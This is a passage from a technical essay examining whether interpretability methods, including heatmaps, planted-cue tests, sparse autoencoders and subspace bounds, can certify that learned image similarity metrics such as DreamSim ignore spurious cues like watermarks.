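To repair CLIP, the researchers went to an early layer and removed the feature maps (the outputs of single learned filters) that responded most strongly to text. The table gives the truck classifier's accuracy (%) as they removed more maps.

| Feature maps removed | Original images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
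| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps restored all the accuracy lost to the logo without reducing accuracy on the original images, but removing 20 was too many. This is much better evidence than a heatmap would be that CLIP's response to the logo depended on those maps, because removing them changed the outcome as the explanation predicted. The test covered only one style of logo and one classification task, however. A different caption could affect the embedding through the remaining maps, and two embeddings can move some distance apart without changing the classifier's choice of truck.

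Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a distance used to find manufacturing defects. Their detector, D2Neighbors, compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones and raises an alarm if even the nearest are too far away. The distance is just the squared difference between pixels. To see which levels of detail it depends on, they rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. If vₖ is the k-th pattern and u is a flawless example, then

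‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))²,

so every pattern has an exact share of the distance. The attributions mostly landed on the real defects, but a noticeable part came from fine grain in the background.

This suggested that the detector would do worse on smoother photographs. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths out fine grain, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The grain had been adding to every distance, and without it some defective products no longer reached the alarm threshold. The F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all images before training and testing raised it to 0.93 with the new resizing.

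I would count this as a success for inspection, with a catch.

The distance here is a hand-written formula, so anyone could have seen in advance that it weights all the wave patterns equally. The formula doesn't show how much fine grain the photographs contain, which became clear only from an attribution on real images.

### What DreamSim responds to

Fu and colleagues studied DreamSim's behaviour by altering images and checking whether its choices changed. Flipping the reference image left to right had the least effect, while removing colour, shading or structure had more. Replacing the foreground with random noise changed more choices than replacing the background.

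One comparison tested DreamSim's choices on ordinary photographs against simple measures of what the pictures contain. The choices agreed more with measures based on the objects in a scene than with those based on background material such as sky and road. They depended on colour more than the choices of CLIP-style embeddings do, but less than those of LPIPS and DISTS. None of the metrics in the comparison agreed with the measure of depth.

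This profile is useful but limited. Except for the flip, the alterations changed all three images in a triplet, which can hide DreamSim's dependence on the altered attribute. The profile also covers only attributes the researchers thought to test. It has no entry for watermarks, so it gives no reason to think DreamSim ignores them.

Later work suggests that the distances themselves often match human judgments. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people compared generated scenes with the originals, and a low DreamSim distance predicted when they would call the two the same, while pixel similarity did not. But a metric that relied on a spurious cue could produce the same agreement.

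### Cues that nobody told the inspector about

In the cases so far, the researchers had some idea of what to look for. Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier work on supervised classifiers had already reported the garbage-truck logo. Certification depends more on how often inspection finds a cue that nobody suspects. An experimenter could measure this by planting a cue in the training data without telling the inspector what it is.

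Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three spurious cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They attached each cue to a single class. They counted a network as reliant on a cue if adding the cue to images from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class. For a network to count as clean, that share had to stay below 10% for every cue.

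The researchers then scored heatmaps from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched an ideal one that highlights only the cue. For the tag on hand X-rays, heatmaps from the reliant networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. The clean networks' heatmaps also highlighted the tag, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the simplest method gave the clean network a higher score than the reliant one (0.76 against 0.71). A heatmap that highlights a watermark is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on it, but doesn't establish that it does. For the blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

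They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a user-supplied concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when those were supplied as concepts. When only ordinary medical concepts were supplied, the results for reliant and clean networks were statistically indistinguishable.

Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for the network that relied on a planted cue.

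| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the network. These are ratings and not detection rates. Someone who gives a 3 may have spotted the cue, or may just find heatmaps confusing. (About half the participants had ever trained a model.)

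Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people get out of them. They replaced the human inspector with a neural network. For each of three cues planted in simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. The inspecting network learned to distinguish the two groups using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then judged explanations from the other 30 of each. It was right between 71% and 89% of the time, depending on the cue and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

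It often succeeded even on images without the cue. Heatmaps revealed the answer 84% to 90% of the time for images from the class that the cue had accompanied in training, but only 59% to 69% of the time for other classes. The first result is better than the linear example would suggest. A deep network may respond to the place where the cue would normally appear, so the cue's absence leaves a trace in the heatmap.

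This weakens the conclusion that explanations are useless for unknown cues. But the second network had trained on 140 labelled examples of networks with and without the cue, so the cue was not really unknown. Someone inspecting a new metric has no such examples, and would need to know which cue to plant in order to make them.

Several later methods make the search more systematic, and they differ in how much the user must know at the start. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a careful version of the planted-cue test. The test puts a coloured square on 0% to 100% of the dog pictures in a training set, then adds the square to pictures of ships to see whether the network classifies them as dogs. The attributions are for ships with the square, so the inspector starts with images that contain the cue. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*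 (2026) maps where in an image a network's shortcuts lie, starting from sensitive attributes the user already knows.

*SpurLens* (2025) needs less help. It takes a list of candidate objects, uses an object detector to find pictures with and without each one, and measures how much the object's presence changes whether a model reports the thing it is supposed to recognise. It then ranks the candidates by the size of this effect. This can reveal a cue that nobody had suspected, provided the cue is on the list and the detector can recognise it. It would miss a background blur, which would not be on a list of objects and which an object detector could not find.

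Some searches have found real problems in real data. Pahde (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, reports finding both planted and naturally occurring artefacts in four medical datasets and reducing their effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) examines the patches that a vision transformer relies on and finds watermarks, secondary objects and inconsistent labels. We can't tell from such findings how many cues the same search missed. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) still describes identifying the specific cues a model has learned as challenging when no labels mark them in the data.

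### Finding a cue and excluding one

Inspection has found features that similarity models use, including some harmful ones, so the second premise is true at least sometimes. But this is not enough for certification, because an inspection that finds no harmful features may have missed some.

The claim that a metric uses only good features covers every feature, so a single bad one refutes it. A heatmap alone can't refute the claim, because clean networks often produce suspicious heatmaps, but an experiment can. If adding a logo to one picture changes the distance by more than the tolerance, the metric does not ignore logos, regardless of later results.

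If inspection finds no bad cue in a metric, the metric is less likely to rely on one, but it still could. Suppose that half of all metrics rely on a bad cue, and that inspection catches 80% of those and never flags a good one. Out of 100 metrics, the 50 good ones pass, and so do 10 of the bad ones, so a metric that passes has a 10 in 60 chance of being bad, or about 17%. If inspection caught 99%, the chance would be about 1%, which might be good enough for many purposes but isn't a proof.

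The catch rate is also hard to know. Researchers can measure it only for cues they think to plant, and the results for a hospital tag and a blurred background were so different that neither is much help in predicting the rate for a third cue. Cues that nobody has noticed may well be harder to detect than a coloured square in the corner. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of candidate cues, because they look for recurring directions in the network's activity, but somebody still has to work out what each direction means.

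Changing the embedding in the linear example to f₁ = shape and f₂ = 0 would exclude the mark, making its row and column in the BiLRP table zero for every possible pair of inputs. As with the zero weights in LPIPS, we know this without testing any pair. But a watermark in a deep network has no weight of its own, so proving that it never affects the distance requires first finding where and how the network represents it.

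## Superposition and directions nobody has labelled

The third premise is that inspection finds all the features a metric uses. Networks often spread a feature over many of the numbers in an embedding and use the same numbers for many features, so an inspector may not find every feature by examining DreamSim's 1,792 numbers one at a time. A space with 1,792 dimensions can hold at most 1,792 directions at right angles to one another, so storing more features than that requires superposition, in which directions overlap. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give superposition as the likely reason why many single neurons in language models are hard to explain. The overlap does little harm when few features are present at once, so rare features are the easiest to store this way.

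### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, and a network uses them to store an input's shape, its texture and whether it carries a mark. The network spaces the three directions evenly in the plane, at 120° to one another:

shape = (1, 0), texture = (−0.5, 0.87), mark = (−0.5, −0.87).

An input's embedding is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the amount of its feature in that input. The metric is the straight-line distance between embeddings, and the builders again want it to depend only on shape.

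None of the inspector's pictures carries the mark. She finds the shape and texture directions, describes both correctly, and then projects texture out, which means subtracting from every embedding the part that lies along the texture direction. This leaves only the component along the line at right angles to texture, whose direction is (0.87, 0.5). Shape has a component of 1 × 0.87 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87 on that line, and the mark has −0.5 × 0.87 − 0.87 × 0.5 = −0.87. Shape and mark now lie on one line with opposite signs, so the distance becomes

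d(x, y) = 0.87|Δshape − Δmark|.

| Change from x to y | Intended distance | Distance before projection | Distance after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rises by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Shape rises by 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Texture rises by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mark appears | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Shape rises by 1 and mark appears | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inspector can test only the first three rows, where the metric looks perfect. Texture has exactly no effect on the distance for any possible pair. On every pair without the mark, the distance is proportional to |Δshape|, so the metric ranks all such pairs correctly. But a picture whose shape is off by 1 becomes an exact match if it also carries the mark.

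The projection caused this fault. Before it, shape and mark pointed in different directions, and the distance in the last row was 1, as intended. The inspector was right about texture, but she still damaged the metric through a feature she didn't know about. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed text-sensitive feature maps from CLIP, the edit could have had a similar side effect without changing any truck's category.

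The original metric also misses a combination of changes. Its three directions add up to zero, so if shape and texture both rise by 1 and the mark appears, the embedding does not change. Any linear embedding with fewer dimensions than features has some combination of changes that cancels out like this, though real inputs may never contain it.

### How sparse autoencoders find and name directions

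Rarity also gives inspectors a way to find overlapping directions. If most pictures had only one of the three properties, their embeddings would lie along three spokes, and anyone who plotted them would see three features in a plane with two axes. A sparse autoencoder does something similar in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It is a small network that turns an embedding f into a list of activations z, then uses them to rebuild the embedding:

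z = σ(Wf + b), f̂ = Dz + c.

The columns of D are the dictionary, a set of directions that usually outnumbers the dimensions of f. The function σ sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize

‖f − f̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity, so that each embedding uses only a few directions. This is the ReLU version. The Top-K version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations. A dictionary feature "fires" on an input when its activation is above zero.

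Training produces directions without names. To name one, people usually look at the inputs on which it fires most strongly and describe what they share. When there are thousands of directions, a language model writes the descriptions, and researchers test each one by checking whether it predicts where the direction fires on other examples. For dictionaries of CLIP embeddings, *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) uses a quicker method. It embeds every word in a large vocabulary with CLIP's text encoder and gives each direction the word whose embedding is most similar. This always returns a word, even when none in the vocabulary fits the direction.

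A description of a feature can also pass its test and still be wrong. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched a language model's dictionaries for features that stand for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they chose the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the words starting with it. The feature for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A written rule for that feature had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.93 on a held-out sample, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of words from each group instead of their true proportions, which favours broad rules. Across 36 dictionaries and 26 letters, the chosen feature closely matched its letter in only 5% of cases.

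Liu and Deng read a feature's role from the weights instead of from examples. They multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to choose its next word, which shows the words the feature promotes. By their thresholds, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent cluster of words. They then switched such features off in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the associated word more than switching off another feature of equal size did. This is good evidence that the labels describe something the model uses. But the method needs an output vocabulary, and a similarity metric outputs only a distance. It also starts from features that a dictionary already contains.

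### How much the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary rarely rebuilds an embedding exactly, so researchers have asked whether the error is noise or contains features that the dictionary missed. One test fits a linear formula that predicts the error, f − f̂, from the embedding f. If the error were pure noise, the formula would fail. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that, in language models, such a formula could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger dictionaries mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones.

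An error with this much structure suggests missed features, though it may have other causes too. The sparsity penalty in ReLU dictionaries tends to make activations too small, and an error that was just a shrunken copy of the embedding would be perfectly predictable even if the dictionary had missed nothing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites more direct evidence of missed features from earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

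If a dictionary contained all of a network's features, retraining it from a different random start should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%.

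Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run was unrelated to them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. ReLU dictionaries were more stable than Top-K ones, and smaller dictionaries were more stable than larger ones.

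Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account of the same problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions. Features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of words and word pieces, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and most responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Deleting these unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as stable features to allow for how rarely they fired. Individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the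 same region of the space each time.

This last result helps with questions about distances, because a distance depends on the whole embedding, and two dictionaries that describe the same region with different axes can both reproduce it. It doesn't help with claims about a particular direction, such as "the metric ignores watermarks." One run might produce a clear watermark feature while another spreads watermarks over five features with other names, and an inspector who had only the second dictionary would see no watermark feature to worry about.

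The weak effect of unstable features is also limited reassurance, because Gerasimov and colleagues averaged it over ordinary text. A feature that fires on one input in 10,000 can barely change that average, even if it determines the outcome every time it fires.

These experiments all used language models, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied image embeddings. They trained dictionaries on DINOv3, a recent successor to one of DreamSim's three networks, using photographs from ten categories. They then tried to identify each category by checking whether one or more dictionary features fired together. The best combinations reached an F1 score of 0.897 with Top-K dictionaries and 0.752 with ReLU ones. A linear classifier trained directly on the original embeddings reached 0.998, so the categories were much harder to separate using the dictionary features than using the embeddings themselves.

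Zhang, Lin and colleagues warn that the two methods did not receive equal supervision. The classifier could use the labels to set a separate weight for every number in the embedding, while the dictionary method could use them only to choose among existing features. The 0.998 also comes from the classifier's own training images. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much information the dictionaries lost.

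Another result suggests that dictionaries may lose little information. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained linear classifiers for 100 categories on both raw embeddings and the full lists of dictionary activations. Accuracy was above 90% in every case for BLIP, a model of images and text, and in 18 of 19 cases for DINOv3, with weaker results for CLIP. These classifiers could combine all the features with any weights, so a dictionary can preserve the information about a category even when no single feature or short list of features matches it. An inspector needs a short list, because a weighted sum of thousands of activations is about as hard to interpret as the original embedding.

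One way to get a more complete dictionary is to train it on a single domain. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million words and word pieces, and compared them with general-purpose dictionaries of the same size. The medical dictionaries explained up to 20% more of the variance in the model's activity on medical text and left less error that could be predicted linearly. Their features were also more specific, with labels such as "infectious mononucleosis". O'Neill and colleagues argue that a dictionary of reasonable size could learn all the features needed for one domain.

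That is encouraging if the certificate covers only that domain. The improvement comes from spending the whole dictionary on what the narrow data contain, so it also increases the number of features that the dictionary leaves out because they never appeared. (How dictionaries cope with other data is a matter for the next section.)

### Features that never fire during inspection

The training loss explains why rare features go missing. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work through a simple model in which a feature is either present or absent and never overlaps with another. If feature i appears in a fraction pᵢ of the inputs, an autoencoder without a direction for it loses 1 each time it appears, and one with a direction pays only the sparsity cost λ. Adding the direction therefore lowers the average loss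 by

pᵢ(1 − λ).

A feature that appears in one picture out of 100 counts a hundred times as much as one that appears in one out of 10,000. The best dictionary with room for N directions contains the N most frequent features, and a bigger dictionary adds the next most frequent ones.

An autoencoder may not discover features very efficiently. Some features, such as the angle at which an object is turned, vary continuously around a circle. In experiments on artificial data, Michaud and colleagues found that an autoencoder could keep lowering its loss by adding directions around one circle. They simulated a dictionary with 100 million directions in which a single common feature behaved like this, and it discovered only 3 million features. They could not establish whether real networks cause this problem. For some other artificial shapes, extra directions soon stopped helping.

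For a mark that appears in none of the inspection pictures, pᵢ is 0, so a direction for it would not lower the loss. A bigger dictionary doesn't help. Two networks could embed unmarked pictures identically but store the mark in different directions. Their embeddings of the inspection pictures would be the same, so an autoencoder trained from the same random start would learn the same dictionary for both. That dictionary cannot contain any information about where either network stores the mark.

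Dictionaries often include dead features, which never fire during training, and the direction of one of these could still line up with the mark by chance. But no inspection picture would make it fire, so the inspector would have no examples from which to name it.

Other features may still partly capture a missing one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues retrained their dictionaries without pictures of tench, a fish that was one of their ten categories, then looked for combinations of features that still picked out tench.

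| Dictionary | F1 for tench, trained with tench | F1 for tench, trained without tench |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With the ReLU dictionary trained without tench, 94% of the pictures selected by the best combination of features were tench, but that combination found only 61% of the tench pictures. Features learned from other categories could evidently be combined to identify most of the tench. This favours dictionaries, because a new watermark might likewise set off existing features for text or logos. However, the researchers used labelled pictures of tench to choose the combination, and an inspector can't do that for a cue she has never thought of. Tench was also the easiest category to separate from the rest with a straight dividing line. Leaving tench out hardly changed how well the dictionaries picked out the other nine categories, so a check on those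 nine would not have revealed the gap.

The obvious remedy is to inspect more varied data, including pictures deliberately covered with marks, stamps and borders. This works for every cue in the new data but, like ordinary testing, it doesn't cover cues that are absent from the data.

### How far the residual can move a distance

To prove that the missed features never matter much, an inspector needs a limit on their combined effect. Write each embedding as f(x) = g(x) + r(x), where g(x) is the part that the labelled features account for and r(x) is the residual. The residual includes the reconstruction error and also any dictionary features that fired but have no trustworthy label. For two inputs,

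f(x) − f(y) = [g(x) − g(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)].

Adding one vector to another changes its length by at most the length of the vector added. The true distance and the explained distance, which uses g alone, therefore satisfy

|‖f(x) − f(y)‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖| ≤ ‖r(x) − r(y)‖ ≤ ‖r(x)‖ + ‖r(y)‖.

So the two distances differ by at most the sum of the lengths of the two residuals. A certificate could use this bound because it holds whatever the residuals contain, but the bound is loose. Suppose every embedding has length 1, so distances run from 0 to 2, and the labelled features account for 90% of each embedding's squared length. Each residual then has a squared length of 0.1 and a length of about 0.316, so the explained distance can be wrong by up to 0.63.

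Two pictures with identical labelled features could be that far apart if their residuals had the full length and pointed in opposite directions. Residuals at right angles to each other would still differ by 0.45. DreamSim's distance is half the square of the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. An explained straight-line distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a DreamSim distance of 0.125, but the true DreamSim distance could be anything from 0 to 0.64. DreamSim's training required a gap of only 0.05 between the better match and the worse one.

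The bound improves slowly because it scales with the square root of the share of squared length that the labelled features leave unexplained. To bring the possible error down to 0.1, the labelled features would have to account for 99.75% of each embedding's squared length. Researchers also usually report explained variance as an average over a dataset, so the features explain less of some inputs than the reported figure.

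The 90% in this example was also measured on known inputs, and a picture with an unfamiliar mark might have a much larger residual. Users could calculate each new picture's residual as a check while the metric is in use, but a certificate needs a limit on the residual, established in advance, for every input in S.

A small residual doesn't show that the labels are right, either. In the 120° example, a marked picture with shape 2 and texture 1 has exactly the same embedding as an unmarked picture with shape 1 and texture 0, because the three directions cancel. The inspector's two features rebuild this embedding as "shape 1, texture 0". The residual is zero and the explained distance is correct for every pair that includes the marked picture, but the description gets its shape wrong and leaves out the mark.

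### Building the metric from named attributes

One reply is that builders could define the distance using only named attributes instead of explaining an existing embedding. This would leave no residual, because the metric would never use the unexplained part. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues proposed such a metric, called CSIM, in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?* (2026) and tried it on photographs of clothes.

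CSIM uses a sparse autoencoder to turn a DINOv3 embedding into a list of concept activations u(x), for concepts such as stripes or long sleeves. Its score is the cosine similarity between two such lists. Before the comparison, users can also multiply each activation by a weight they choose. For this weighting, Roberts and colleagues trained a dictionary of 100 concepts and kept the 59 they judged relevant.

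The weights have roughly the intended effect. Long-sleeved garments had an average similarity of 0.50 to short-sleeved ones before any intervention. Giving the sleeve concepts a weight of zero raised this to 0.59, and using only the sleeve concepts lowered it to 0.09. The weights worked less well for V-necks and crew necks, where ignoring the neckline concepts raised the similarity only from 0.63 to 0.64. Roberts and colleagues think that other differences between the garments, such as their patterns, dominated the score. It is also possible that some of the remaining concepts respond to necklines.

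A metric like CSIM makes the third premise true in one sense. The formula lists every quantity that affects the score, and a weight of zero removes a concept from every comparison, which is an advantage over DreamSim. But each quantity comes from a trained network, and people named it by summarizing the pictures they looked at. The formula doesn't prevent the "stripes" activation from responding to a watermark.

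The 120° example already contains such a metric. After the inspector projects out texture, one number remains for each picture, 0.87(shape − mark). This number is a perfect shape detector on all her data, so she could reasonably call it "shape". A metric that compares pictures by this number alone uses one named attribute and has no residual, but it scores a marked picture with shape 3 as an exact match for an unmarked picture with shape 2. To rule out such errors, she would have to show that the detector responds only to shape on every input in S, which is the original problem again for a smaller network output.

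Detectors can also fail to respond when they should. With a dictionary of 1,000 concepts and no user weights, CSIM gave a photograph and its greyscale copy a similarity of 0.997. When the researchers inverted the colours, the score was still 0.956, slightly higher than for a rotation of up to three degrees (0.946). Roberts and colleagues count greyscale and inversion among the changes that a good metric should penalize. They attribute the high scores to the DINOv3 embeddings themselves. If they are right, reweighting the concepts can do little to help. They have not yet compared CSIM with human judgements.

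Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, build a metric from simpler components: brightness at three scales, and colour. The score is a weighted sum of four terms, with weights fitted to human judgements. For each component, a trained network looks at the reference image X and predicts an average image μ(X) and a matrix L(X), which determine how much each kind of difference should count. Apart from a part that depends only on X, the term for a second image Y is

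−½‖L(X)ᵀ(Y − μ(X))‖².

Once the reference X is fixed, μ(X) and L(X) are known numbers, and the score is an explicit formula in the pixels of Y. The formula fully describes what the metric responds to for that reference, so an inspector could calculate exactly how much any watermark on Y would change the score, even for unseen images. But a different reference gives a different μ and L, and the network that predicts them is as hard to interpret as any other, so a watermark on X could change the score in ways that the formula doesn't show.

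## Whether explanations still hold when the inputs change

An inspector who has correctly described every feature in her pictures knows how the metric treats those pictures. The fourth premise is that her description also holds for inputs she has never seen. This premise can fail in two ways.

Suppose two networks both embed every daylight photograph as (shape, texture, 0), and the inspector's dictionary for each correctly names the first two axes but omits the third. At night, street lamps add glare. In the first network, glare adds to the first number, so a night photograph with shape 2, texture 1 and glare 1 has the embedding (3, 1, 0). The direction she called "shape" now also responds to glare, so her label is wrong. In the second network, glare appears in the third number, and the same photograph has the embedding (2, 1, 1). Her labels are still right, but her explanation omits a direction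 that the network now uses.

In both networks, the night photograph is at distance 1 from a daylight photograph with the same shape and texture, although the builders want 0. The dictionary has no direction for the third number of (2, 1, 1), so it leaves that number as a residual. It rebuilds (3, 1, 0) perfectly, as "shape 3", and leaves no residual. An inspector who monitors residuals could therefore notice a missing direction, but not a label that has become inaccurate.

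The experiments below all used language models or image classifiers, not a similarity metric like DreamSim. These models also turn inputs into internal activations that people try to explain.

### Simplified models that mislead

People usually explain a network by interpreting only the few directions that account for most of its activity. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) made an early direct test of whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They ran each simplified network and compared its answers with the original's.

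Their main task was matching brackets. They trained small transformers on 200,000 strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The networks made no mistakes on new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, and almost none on unfamiliar arrangements. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the networks were right about 75% of the time.

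To choose a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer computes how deeply each position is nested. The second layer then takes the dot product of a vector for the current position (the query) and a vector for each earlier position (the key), and gives the most weight to the positions with the highest scores. This step is called attention, and its dot product is itself a small learned similarity score.

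Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. First, they projected the queries and keys onto the few directions that captured most of their variation across 1,000 training strings. Second, they grouped the query and key vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. Third, they left the vectors unchanged but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, whereas the original model spreads some of it over other positions.

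The version projected onto only four dimensions gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar arrangements. An inspector who saw this would have had good reason to trust a four-dimensional explanation. But on unfamiliar arrangements, the simplified version often gave different answers from the original, which was still almost perfect. Even with eight dimensions, it did poorly on some strings with depths of 11 and 12 that the original handled well. The simplified vectors seem to keep mainly coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is often sufficient for easier strings.

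Concentrating the attention on one position produced the opposite error. This version matched the original on everything except the deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but still answered wrongly because it also attended to other positions. Overstating accuracy is the more dangerous error for certification, because it makes the network look better than it is.

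More varied data might improve the projections and clusters. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for generalisation while accounting for little of the variation, and a method that keeps the directions with the most variation would still drop it. More data could not help the version with concentrated attention, because the researchers used no data to build it.

Similar gaps appeared in larger networks trained on Java code to predict the next character. When one part of the attention (a head) was simplified at a time, the simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when the next character belonged to a name that had already appeared in the program. Simplifying one head, which seems to copy such names, reduced agreement on these characters to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for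 the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket. So a simplification may still hold on new inputs if the detail it dropped isn't needed to process them.

### Labels that fit only one kind of data

Friedman and colleagues compare their results with early research on the retina, which used bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, and no experiment with such simple stimuli could have revealed this.

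Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for a similar problem in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2. They searched for a feature for answerability, which is whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, about short passages from the SQuAD dataset. The best features separated answerable from unanswerable questions with about 80% accuracy, while a linear classifier that used all the activations reached about 90%.

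An inspector might reasonably have labelled these features "answerable question". But their accuracy varied widely on other data:

- Several did very well on equations, some of which contained an unknown variable.
- A few did well on another set of passage questions, and on questions about the ages of people who might or might not be celebrities.
- They did badly on yes-or-no questions.

An earlier layer's dictionary did contain good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the standard search on SQuAD had missed them. Heindrich and colleagues could recognise these features because they had labelled examples of the new kinds of question. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on other data it did no better than the best single feature.

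The linear classifier was also unreliable and did badly on the celebrity questions, so the problem isn't limited to sparse autoencoders. However, the study covers only one language model. When the researchers tried some dictionaries for another, Llama 3, they found no answerability features.

A metric could have the same problem. An inspector might use printed logos to find its "watermark" feature, while a different feature responds to handwritten signatures.

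### Measuring the directions left out

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study how the directions a network uses change with its inputs. Let h be the vector of activations at one layer, and let M be the average of hhᵀ over a set of inputs. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared activity along one of them. From largest to smallest, the eigenvalues are λ₁, …, λ_d, where d is the number of dimensions. The r directions with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace.

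A dictionary also has a subspace, spanned by the r directions in which its columns are strongest. If Π stands for the matrix that projects onto a subspace, the faithfulness gap is

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖,

where Π_new projects onto the active subspace for the new inputs, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In terms of the angles θᵢ between the two subspaces, Δ² = 2 Σᵢ sin²θᵢ. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are at right angles.

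Projecting an activation onto r directions loses whatever lies outside them. The active subspace keeps this loss as small as possible on average, and the dictionary's subspace may lose more. Lim and colleagues prove that the excess, measured as an average squared length, satisfies

½(λ_r − λ_{r+1}) Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ½(λ₁ − λ_d) Δ²,

where the eigenvalues are those for the new inputs and λ_r is larger than λ_{r+1}.

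Suppose there are three dimensions with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 0, and r = 1. If the dictionary's direction is 30° away from the most active one, Δ² = 2 sin² 30° = 0.5, and the excess must lie between 0.5 and 1. It is 0.5 if the dictionary's direction tilts towards the second most active direction and 1 if it tilts towards the inactive one. Any gap therefore produces some excess, but a small gap can't produce a large excess. Lim and colleagues also prove that the active subspace can't move far if M changes little, provided that λ_r and λ_{r+1} are well separated on the familiar data.

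This upper bound limits an average, so it can't certify the explanation for each input. If one photograph in a million moves the activations in a new direction, M hardly changes, and the gap can stay close to zero even though the explanation is badly wrong about that photograph.

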